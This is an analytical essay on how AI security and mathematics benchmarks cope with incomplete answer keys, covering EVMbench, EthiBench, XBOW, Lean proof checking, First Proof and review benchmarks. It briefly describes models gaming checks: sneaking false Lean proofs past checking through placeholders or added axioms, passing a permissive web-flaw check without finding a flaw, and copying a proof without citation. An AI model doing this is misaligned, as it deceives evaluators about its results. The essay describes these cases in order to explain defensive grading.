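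When a benchmark ignores everything outside its list, the score depends on the list being right. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, disputes at least four of EVMbench's high-severity entries. Its researchers looked only at audits dated after August 2025, which the tested models were less likely to have seen in training. All four disputed entries concern code for Tempo, a payments blockchain. One describes a customer canceling the same order twice for a double refund. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation clears a field that the second needs, so the second always fails. Another relies on how numbers behaved in an older version of the programming language.

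OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it may benefit if customers distrust the benchmark. But EVMbench is open source, and other engineers can check the four claims against the code. The firm doesn't say how many entries it reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate for the whole answer key from its finding.

If four of 120 entries are wrong, an agent that repeats the auditors' mistakes can score up to 3.3 percentage points higher than one that doesn't. OpenZeppelin argues that this is enough to reorder a leaderboard. That is true in the middle of Peng and colleagues' ranking, where ten of the 26 configurations found between 31 and 35 vulnerabilities. Four wrong entries couldn't have changed first place, because the winner found 12 more vulnerabilities than the runner-up.

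### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

A company can reduce the risk of false entries by using vulnerabilities it has already confirmed and fixed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) did this at Airbnb in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. The vulnerabilities came from outside researchers who report flaws for rewards, from hired testers and from Airbnb's own engineers.

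Each entry is tied to the code change that fixed it, so the vulnerability should be present just before that change and absent just after. In one task, agents searched the code from before the fix. For this task, a language model compared the code before and after each fix, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept the 49 cases in which it found the vulnerability only in the earlier version. In the other task, with 40 cases, agents reviewed the change that had introduced the vulnerability.

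A judge model decided whether acting on an agent's findings would have substantially fixed the known vulnerability. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri call the answer key "incomplete by construction" because it contains only vulnerabilities that someone reported and Airbnb confirmed. They therefore don't count unlisted findings as false, and they measure recall but not precision.

In the search task, Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus 4.7 found 37%. GPT-5.5 led the review task with 52%. There were so few cases that only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in the review task was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and the researchers hadn't validated its verdicts against human ones at scale.

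The judge marked Sonnet as having missed the known vulnerability in nine search cases, but Sonnet reported at least one finding in each, and five on average. In one case, the known vulnerability exposed private messages through a single endpoint, a point where a program accepts requests. Sonnet instead reported eight missing permission checks on five related endpoints.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri first describe these eight findings as possibly genuine. They then conclude that Sonnet found multiple real vulnerabilities in most of the cases where it missed the known one, but they report no expert review to support this stronger claim. The nine cases contain only about 45 findings, so Airbnb's engineers could probably check them all in a few days.

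Recall also doesn't reward agents for leaving out doubtful findings. In the review task, Airbnb's instructions told agents to prefer missing a theoretical issue over generating noise, but following this advice could only lower their score.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest measuring precision with labeled findings on code that has no known vulnerabilities. Experts would still have to examine each finding, because such code may have undiscovered vulnerabilities.

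### Counting unlisted reports as false

Counting every unlisted report as false penalizes a system for reporting real vulnerabilities missing from the list as well as false alarms. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) shows how many reports this rule can affect. The study tested a multi-stage system on Node.js packages, which are reusable pieces of JavaScript code. The first stage lists as many possible vulnerabilities as it can, and the next discards those that don't look exploitable. Later stages try to confirm the rest by running the code.

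The researchers used 517 packages from two public collections, SecBench.js and VulcaN. The answer keys list the file that contains each vulnerability, and a report counted as a match if it named the same file.

| | SecBench.js | VulcaN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports matching no listed file, before filtering | 22.9% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| Reports matching no listed file, after filtering | 20.9% | 29.2% | 23.3% |
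| Listed files missed, before filtering | 4.3% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Listed files missed, after filtering | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.6% |

If all the unmatched reports counted as false, precision before filtering would be about 75%. Ni and colleagues don't count them all as false because the labels may be incomplete. They attribute the unmatched reports partly to missing labels and partly to over-reporting by their system, but don't estimate how much each contributes. If every match is correct, true precision could be from about 75% to 100%.

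The filter barely reduced the share of unmatched reports. On VulcaN the share rose slightly, and the filter also discarded the only reports on some listed files. A good filter should have removed many of the unmatched reports if most were false. Either many of them were real or the filter was poor at telling real reports from false ones, and these results don't show which.

Matching reports by file also causes errors. A false report can match if the file it names contains some other vulnerability, and a correct report can fail to match if it places the vulnerability in a different file from the one in the key.

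Better evidence of over-reporting comes from 260 recently published packages that had no answer key, which Ni and colleagues chose because they contained suspicious code patterns. The system reported possible vulnerabilities in 112 of them, but after running the code and inspecting the results by hand, the researchers accepted only 36. They excluded doubtful cases, so the true number may be higher. The packages in the public collections, by contrast, were all known to contain a vulnerability, so a report on them is more likely to be right. Counting unlisted reports as false may therefore be less unfair on ordinary software than on these benchmarks.

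### Reviewing reports and extending the key

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, May 2026) proposes EthiBench, a protocol for evaluating AI agents that do penetration testing, which means searching a system for weaknesses with its owner's permission. Its answer key grows as agents find new vulnerabilities. Most of the team works at Ethiack, which sells automated penetration testing.

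Researchers first write an entry for each known vulnerability, with a name, a category and a description. An entry that is too general may match any report of the same type of vulnerability, while one that is too specific may exclude a valid report that describes a different route to the vulnerability or gives different evidence.

A language model then compares every report with every entry and decides whether they describe the same vulnerability. It may match one report to several entries, or several reports to one entry. A program resolves these overlaps by selecting the largest possible set of matches in which no report or entry appears twice.

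Suppose report 1 matches entries X and Y, while report 2 matches only X. Pairing report 1 with X would leave report 2 unpaired, so the program pairs report 1 with Y and report 2 with X. If report 3 also matches only X, it counts as a duplicate. Report 4 matches nothing and counts as a false positive. Precision is two out of three because the formula leaves out duplicates. This pairing favors vague reports, since a report that could describe either of two vulnerabilities gets credit for whichever one is not paired with another report.

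EthiBench initially treats unlisted reports as false. Experts periodically review these reports and add any vulnerabilities they confirm to the answer key. They also rewrite entries that are too vague or too strict. The software then rescores the systems with the new key. Conde and colleagues recommend reviewing only new types of unmatched reports and entries that repeatedly match several reports. They expect the work to decrease as the key matures.

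To check the judge, security researchers selected 50 reports that they had already assessed, half matches and half false positives. GPT-5.4 Mini misclassified about one on average, by calling a match a duplicate. Unlike the test of EVMbench's judge, this one used reports that agents had written. But the reports weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true error rate could be as high as 11% with one error in 50.

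### What EthiBench's first key contains

The first EthiBench key lists 108 vulnerabilities in three web applications. Sixty are in a practice banking app called vuln-bank, 28 are in one called paygoat, and 20 are in xben-090. The xben-090 application comes from a benchmark in which an agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* lists 18 vulnerabilities in xben-090 that don't count in this pass-or-fail test, so an agent could report all 18 and still fail.

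Conde and colleagues started with vulnerabilities that the applications' authors had disclosed and extended the list through repeated experiments and analysis. The paper and its appendices do not separate the entries that came from agents' reports from those that people found. They also give no scores from before the list was extended, so readers cannot tell how much the additions changed the results.

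The key matches only particular versions of the software. According to the documentation for the scoring program, Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, users have to install the July 2025 version of vuln-bank. Its main file has since grown from about 1,700 lines to 2,500, and the key doesn't cover vulnerabilities in the new code.

Conde and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent software and models, running each three times on every application. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1, with a precision of 81%. With the same model, Strix, an open-source testing agent, had a precision 14 percentage points higher but a recall 19 points lower. Even after the experts had extended the key, nearly a fifth of the reports counted in Claude Code's precision did not match any vulnerability in it. Some of these reports may describe vulnerabilities that the experts also missed.

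The team also merged each system's three runs and scored them together. This nearly doubled Strix's recall with Sonnet, but another agent, PentAGI, lost so much precision with the same model that its F1 fell on two of the three applications. Part of that loss may come from how the program handles repeated reports. When it merges the runs, it discards repeats that match an entry in the key but counts all other repeats again. Suppose a system makes the same 15 reports in each run, 10 of which match the key. Each run has a precision of 10/15, or 0.67. The merged runs have 10 matches and 15 unmatched reports, so precision falls to 0.40 although the system has reported nothing new. If the five unmatched reports are surplus findings, the system loses points for each of them three times.

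### Which systems a maintained key favors

Reviewing reports makes the answer key fairer to the systems that made them, but a new system's unlisted discoveries count as errors until reviewers confirm them. Suppose a new system makes 60 reports on the EthiBench applications. Forty-five match the 108 entries, 10 are true but unlisted, and five are false. Its initial precision is 75% and its recall is 42%, below the 46% recall of an older system that found 50 of the listed vulnerabilities. After reviewers add the 10 discoveries, the new system's precision rises to 92% and its recall to 47%. The older system's recall falls to 42% because the key now has 118 entries, so the review reverses the two systems' order on recall.

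The people who maintain the key may also have a system in the test. Ethiack later scored its own agent, Hackian, against the same key and reported that it beat Claude Code on F1 by about 12 points when both used Sonnet 4.6. The company acknowledges that readers should be wary of a vendor whose agent wins on its own benchmark, and it has published the protocol and key so others can repeat the test. Publishing the key lets outsiders look for wrong entries, but it doesn't reveal vulnerabilities missing from the key. Ethiack's account also doesn't make clear whether Hackian's reports helped build the key. If they did, the key probably contains a larger share of Hackian's findings than of its competitors'.

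Scores from different versions of an answer key aren't directly comparable. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* describes later experiments that used an updated key the company hadn't yet released, so outsiders couldn't use it to score other systems. NetSPI reduces this confusion by publishing the key's version with every score.

NetSPI also divides a system's results by those of NetSPI trainees on the same application. If the answer key lacks vulnerabilities that the system and the trainees both tend to find, both lose precision and the ratio changes little. The ratio doesn't correct for unlisted vulnerabilities that only the system finds. The headline score also stops rising once a system matches the trainees, although NetSPI publishes uncapped ratios beside it.

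### The cost of expert review

Reviewing takes longer as the number of systems grows and as each reports more. In Peng and colleagues' test, 26 configurations each examined up to 40 projects, producing roughly 1,000 reports. If each report contained five unlisted findings and an expert needed half an hour per finding, a full review would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Different systems often report the same thing, so grouping similar findings would reduce this time considerably.

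Reviewers could also save time by checking a random 50 of each configuration's 200 unlisted findings. This would take 650 hours and give the share of true findings to within about 12 percentage points, which would be enough to expose an agent that reports almost everything as a vulnerability. But most unlisted findings would stay out of the key, so measured recall would still depend mainly on what the auditors had found.

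If an expert reviewing carelessly to save time accepts a plausible but false report, the key gains an error, and the system that made the report earns credit every time it repeats the mistake. OpenZeppelin recommends that every entry include a reproducible demonstration and that benchmarks have a formal process for removing disputed entries. A maintained key needs both because its entries may come from the same systems it is used to score.

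## Checking a finding by running it or by formal proof

Expert review is slow because the reviewer has to work out from a description whether a finding is true. A direct check moves most of that work to the system, which submits evidence with its finding. The grader then tests the evidence without consulting a list of expected answers. For example, if a system reports that 8,051 isn't a prime number, it can supply the factors 83 and 97, and the grader can multiply them to confirm the finding without having known the factors beforehand.

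A correct finding that is missing from the reference answers, which EVMbench would not count, therefore earns the same credit as one that is listed. But this method works only for findings that a system can demonstrate.

### Evidence that ordinary code can test

Asking a language model whether a reported vulnerability is real works badly, mostly because real ones are so rare that even a low error rate produces more false positives than true ones. In the 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 is ill. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably catch the one ill person but also flag about 100 healthy people, so only about 1% of positive results are right. For 90% of them to be right, the test could wrongly flag at most about one in 90,000 healthy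 people.

Vulnerabilities are rare too. XBOW, the company where Dolan-Gavitt builds AI agents that search software for vulnerabilities, got very high false-positive rates when it simply asked a model for a verdict. Letting the agents run commands didn't solve the problem. One agent read a password file on its own machine and mistook it for the target's.

XBOW now asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code. In the simplest version, the testers plant a long random string where outsiders shouldn't be able to read it, such as in a protected file or another user's private profile. If the agent returns the string, which is too long to guess, some protection has failed. The testers don't have to know in advance which flaw the agent will use.

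Planting a string requires control over the target. For some kinds of flaw, XBOW can work without that control by asking the agent for instructions that should produce a particular effect. A program then follows the instructions and checks for the effect. The designers have to decide how much evidence to require, since accepting a single example lets through more false alarms, while requiring a method that works in general rejects more real flaws.

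The checking code can also contain mistakes. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways a model passed the check for one type of web flaw without finding one, each time because the code was too permissive. Checks based on planted strings were harder to cheat. Even though a benchmark that relies on direct checks has no answer key to audit, someone still has to audit its checking code.

XBOW used these checks on publicly available web applications. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more. Dolan-Gavitt found that locating the software's maintainers and sending them reports was harder to automate than confirming the flaws. The talk doesn't give the number of reports that maintainers rejected, so the "zero false positives" in its title describes the method's aim more than a measured rate.

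### What a successful run leaves open

Even a planted string can produce a kind of false positive. Dolan-Gavitt cites home storage devices, many of which are designed to let users read every file on them. An agent that retrieves a string from such a device has shown that it can read the file, but the owner intended users to have that access.

The same question applies to crashes. If a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain damaged file, the bug is real and reproducible, but the user loses only a few seconds. The same crash in a public server could take a business offline. Running the program shows only that it crashes, so someone still has to judge what an attacker would gain. When curl's maintainers sorted their 45 reports, they judged most of the real bugs to be harmless. A benchmark that counts crashes also has to group them by bug, because one bug can crash a program in many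 ways.

Flaws in a program's design or business logic often produce no visible failure. If an online shop accepts the same discount code twice, the software runs as written, and only someone who knows the shop's rules can tell that this is a flaw. XBOW planted strings by hand to look for such flaws, and found one in Redmine, a project-management program, that let users get around its access rules. But this method works only when the flaw exposes something secret, so it wouldn't catch the reused discount code.

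Some tests compare two versions of a program to check whether a particular flaw caused a crash. CyberGym, a benchmark introduced in 2025 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an agent a description of a known vulnerability and the code from before the fix. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. If the input crashes both, either a different flaw caused the crash or the fix was incomplete.

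This rule is sensible when the task is to reproduce a known vulnerability, but it brings back the problem of the incomplete list. An agent that finds a different flaw, still present after the fix, fails the task. The CyberGym researchers investigated attempts that the benchmark had scored as failures because their inputs also crashed the fixed versions, and found incomplete fixes and previously unknown vulnerabilities.

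### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, the evidence is a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2k and 2m, add them, and rearrange the sum as 2(k + m), which is even by definition. In Lean, each of these steps must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem by a fixed rule. Users can write shortcuts that leave out tedious steps, and Lean expands them into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step.

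The result of the kernel's check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. A model can guess, try approaches that fail and explain its own argument incorrectly, and none of that matters if the final version passes. The argument also doesn't have to resemble one that a mathematician would have used.

A model under test might still try to get a false proof accepted by inserting a placeholder where a hard step should be, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the benchmark of 68 open problems that Epoch AI introduced in September 2026, describes how a program called Comparator guards against all of these. Comparator, which comes from the organization that develops Lean, requires the submitted statement and every definition behind it to be identical to the benchmark's own copy. It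 also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again on a separate installation.

The benchmark's users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment that Comparator runs in. Burnham says Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be very rare and easy to recognize.

### The statement still has to be right

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a benchmark includes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but whoever translates it into Lean leaves out "greater than 2." A model can disprove the statement immediately, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Lean's kernel will correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be open.

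Other mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Because of these conventions, a Lean statement can look the same as a hard mathematical statement but be easy to prove. A statement can also begin with conditions that nothing satisfies, in which case any conclusion follows.

Proving a correctly formalized statement can settle less than the statement's label suggests. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom examined the nine statements and found that they belong to seven problems, because some are parts or variants of the same one. The agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. The fifth problem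 uses the word "density", which has several meanings, and the agent had settled the problem for two of them and left a third open. It had settled two of three parts of the sixth problem and only a variant of the seventh. All nine proofs are valid, so the count is lower only because of what the statements cover.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For one result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the paper is 199 pages, but the formal statement is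 nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An expert can read nine lines in a few minutes, and Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in them.

### FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Since the benchmark has no stored answers, the formal statements of the problems are the part that could contain errors. Volunteers had already written 50 of the 68 statements for a public collection that Google maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18, all of which Bloom reviewed. Burnham says that errors may remain and that Epoch was looking for more reviewers.

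A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. This is an advantage over two earlier sets of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a model has to find an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, the task can't be solved, and Epoch estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the tasks in its FrontierMath set. Each problem also needs its own test code. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their code might not have recognized a correct solution.

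Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this didn't count toward the score because it cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software had used another model's, which were about half as high.

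Two successes against none is a small difference that could be luck. Further attempts with Astra make luck less likely, although they used larger budgets and varied settings and don't count as benchmark scores.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
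| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved problems 74 and 126, the two that count, every time it tried them. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The two disproofs are a good argument for direct checks, because an answer key based on expert opinion would probably have marked them wrong. Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose subsets all have different sums. In 1931 Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph existed, and Astra proved that it doesn't. Comparator accepted all six of Astra's disproofs of problem 74, which appear to use three different arguments.

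A score of 3% may understate what the models can do, because they also have to write their proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another well-known conjecture of Erdős, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Burnham. The proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be built up from first principles. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model that found such a proof but reached its spending limit before finishing the code would score nothing. A model would also score nothing for showing that one of the conjectures implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often accept as a final answer.

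### Human referees at First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has people read the proofs, which avoids the work of formalizing them. Its first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the answers were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

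For the second batch, the organizers recruited 30 referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. They hid the systems' identities behind animal names and gave each of the 39 solutions to two or three referees. (One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault.)

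The referees chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two count as a pass. The organizers told referees to give a proof with an error or gap minor revisions only if they were so sure a specialist could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. Otherwise, it needed major revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly written. The editors then combined the referees' opinions into one verdict.

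| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Between them, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. Most verdicts were clear, but referees disagreed about some. They debated whether to reject one of ProofCouncil's solutions or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a "fact" that ProofCouncil wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. One referee placed a ChatGPT solution between major revisions and rejection.

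Neither of these disagreements changed the number of passes, since both grades are failures, but others may have. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven out of ten, because some answers were on the edge of passing. The verdicts above add up to six.

A pass is also weak evidence that a journal would publish the proof. Three systems passed on a problem about Möbius bands by adapting an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. ProofCouncil's proof followed that paper line by line in places, including its labels, and never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's proof immediately. They were right to pass it in a test of correctness, but treating the passes as a measure of original research would overrate the systems.

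### Correct proofs unlike the authors' own

The referees had the contributors' solutions but didn't require the AI systems to match them. In one problem, coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors had proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

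The two answers are very different, and neither covers all values of p. A grader with only the contributors' answer would have had good reason to mark ProofCouncil wrong. The referees judged its mathematics correct and new, and asked for minor revisions. They also noted that it had missed a connection to a known conjecture, which would have given it the contributors' result too.

Another problem asked what a family of coefficients counts. Three systems gave correct answers, each counting different objects, and none matched the contributors' answer. The referees found some answers more natural than others but passed all three. On a problem about random processes, ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

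Recognizing such solutions takes a lot of work. If all 30 referees worked for the full two days of the meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time per solution. That is quick by academic standards, since reviewing a proof usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. The referees found that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones. One solution skipped the central difficulty by citing a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

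The organizers repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems, five systems and another 30 reviewers. In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which addresses the problem of the uncredited Möbius proof. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and every problem had at least one correct solution (First Proof, 2026). Astra's answers cost $36 to produce and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

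Human referees have to review each new system's work afresh, so it is very tempting to go back to comparing answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested another system, Ansatz, on the October problems and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. The paper acknowledges that this is not a review of the proofs. The comparison could pass a wrong proof of the right result, or fail a correct result that differs from the published one, like ProofCouncil's on the coins.

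### Counting what the system missed

A direct check can establish that a reported finding is true, but not how many findings the system missed. Suppose a program has 100 real flaws. An agent reports 50 findings, of which 40 are real, and it can demonstrate 25 of those. The grader accepts those 25 and one false finding, for a precision of 96%. The other 15 real findings don't count because the agent couldn't demonstrate them, and the grader's results don't show that the agent missed another 60 flaws.

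Benchmark builders can estimate recall by planting flaws themselves. An early attempt was LAVA-M, a set of four small programs from 2016. Its makers, including Dolan-Gavitt, used software to insert the bugs, and each bug prints its own number when an input triggers it. The official list contained only the bugs they had triggered themselves. In 2018 Peng Chen and Hao Chen tested Angora, a fuzzer, which runs other programs on many varied inputs and watches for crashes. Angora triggered 103 inserted bugs that weren't on the list. In one of the four programs, it triggered 48 bugs, but the list had only 44, which would make its recall 109%.

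The printed numbers proved that the extra bugs were real, so the list was incomplete even though people had inserted the bugs on purpose. The numbers didn't establish the correct total, because there may be other inserted bugs that neither the makers nor Angora could trigger.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, planted flaws in real open-source software for its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 that nobody had planted. DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, so it could calculate what share the systems had found. The other 18 are arguably more useful discoveries, since they were real weaknesses in software that people use, but nobody can tell whether they were most of the natural flaws in that code or a small fraction. The share of planted flaws found is a poor guide to this, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find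 than those programmers create by accident.

Capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two systems' lists, can help a little. When every finding has passed a direct check, false reports no longer distort that overlap. But the estimate will still be too low if both systems find the same easy flaws, and a direct check makes this worse by leaving out flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

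Mathematical benchmarks have a fixed number of problems, so a system's failures can be counted, but what a failure means depends on the problem. Every First Proof problem has a short human solution, so a system that fails on one has missed an achievable solution. Nobody knows whether the 63 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures that Astra left unresolved also have short solutions. Some may have short proofs that it overlooked, others may need ideas that are decades away, and a few could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

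## Science tests whose expert annotations are incomplete

A computer can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether a protein repairs DNA, whether an experiment needed another control group, or whether a faint change on an X-ray is early arthritis. To find out, someone has to run an experiment, follow patients for years or make an expert judgment. Even then the answer may be uncertain, because an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim it tests.

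Benchmark builders in empirical science therefore use substitutes for a direct check. They treat experts' opinions as the answer key, plant errors in known places, have a second group label the same cases, or wait for later evidence. Each method can leave correct findings without credit, but the methods don't all miss the same ones.

### Human reviews as the key for AI reviews

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, several experts review it. Researchers often score AI reviewing systems by how closely their comments match those of the human reviewers. To examine how much the human reviews leave out, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, collected reviews of 3,900 papers from two machine-learning conferences and sorted the comments into 23 types, such as experimental design, notation and ethics. On average, a single reviewer commented on 5.1 of the types, and a paper's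 reviewers together covered 9.2. For one paper in six, no reviewer discussed whether the work was significant. Some omissions are appropriate, since a paper that uses no personal data needs no comment on privacy.

The researchers then tested whether the gaps lowered AI reviewers' scores. They took reviews written by four models and split each one into comments of types that the human reviewers had also made and comments of types that no human reviewer had made. A language model scored each part from 1 to 5 against the same human reviews. The test used only papers for which neither part was more than twice as long as the other.

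| Measure | Average score difference for types the human reviewers hadn't covered |
|---|---|
| Correctness (agreement with the human comments) | −0.27 |
| Thoroughness (how fully it covers the human comments) | −0.35 |
| Grounding (whether it refers to a specific part of the paper) | −0.23 |
| Verifiability (whether readers can check its reasons) | −0.16 |
| Clarity | −0.15 |

All four models lost points on every measure. Correctness fell by 0.16 to 0.37, and thoroughness by 0.27 to 0.44.

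Deng and colleagues conclude that incomplete human reviews put valid comments at a disadvantage. But they don't report checking whether the comments were valid, and models may write worse comments on topics the reviewers didn't cover. Clarity scores also fell, by 0.15, though clarity shouldn't depend on what the reviewers covered. If that drop reflects a general difference in quality, gaps in the human reviews would explain only about 0.12 of the drop in correctness and 0.20 of the drop in thoroughness.

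Even the full drops are surprisingly small for comments that have no counterpart in the key. A strict grader would have given most of these comments the lowest score. The judge probably gave credit to comments that sounded reasonable or were loosely related to something a human wrote.

CoCoReviewBench scores each type of comment separately and skips any type that no human reviewer covered. If an AI reviewer raises a sound ethical concern and no human reviewer commented on ethics, the concern doesn't affect its score. Within a type that is scored, a sound comment can still fail to match the human reviews. For example, if the human reviewers asked for one more comparison and the model points out that the test data had leaked into the training data, the model's comment doesn't match theirs, even though both are about experimental design.

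The choice of grader can matter more than these gaps. On ROUGE-L, an older measure that counts overlapping words, Llama 3.3 70B scored above the human reviewers and GPT-5.2 scored far below them. When each type was scored separately, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.59 points above the human reviewers and Llama averaged 0.30 points below them.

The key also contains false entries, because reviewers misread papers. Authors can reply to their reviewers, and a senior reviewer then writes a summary called a meta-review. Deng and colleagues used language models to find comments that a paper's authors had disputed, and dropped those where the senior reviewer seemed to agree with the authors. This removed at least one comment for 76% of the papers. PhD students checked these decisions for a sample of 50 papers and found about 80% correct for accepted papers but only 50% for rejected ones. A negative meta-review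 often doesn't address the disputed point, so it is weak evidence of who was right.

### Expert preferences between research proposals

An author can sometimes prove a reviewer wrong by pointing to a page of the paper. A judgment about which of two research projects is more promising is much harder to refute, because nobody yet knows how either will turn out.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from such judgments. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. In the benchmark, a model sees two proposals and predicts which one a researcher scored higher.

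At first the researchers agreed on 53% of the comparisons, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterward, researchers from different pairs agreed only 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the one who supplied the label was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons, which left 92. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these.

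The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. The other models all scored between about 40% and 60%, the range that guessing could produce over 92 comparisons. These models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Noisy labels explain only a little of this. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers independently pick it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

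agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 77% implies that the labels are right about 87% of the time (p ≈ 0.87). A model that always picked the better proposal would score 87%, and a model that scores 60% would be picking the better one about 64% of the time. This assumes that the researchers' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten favor the same kind of project, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the labels will be less than 87% accurate.

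Random errors in the labels can't push a score below 50%. A score well below that means a model consistently prefers what the researchers rejected, and Fable 5 seems to do this when both proposals in a pair answer the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

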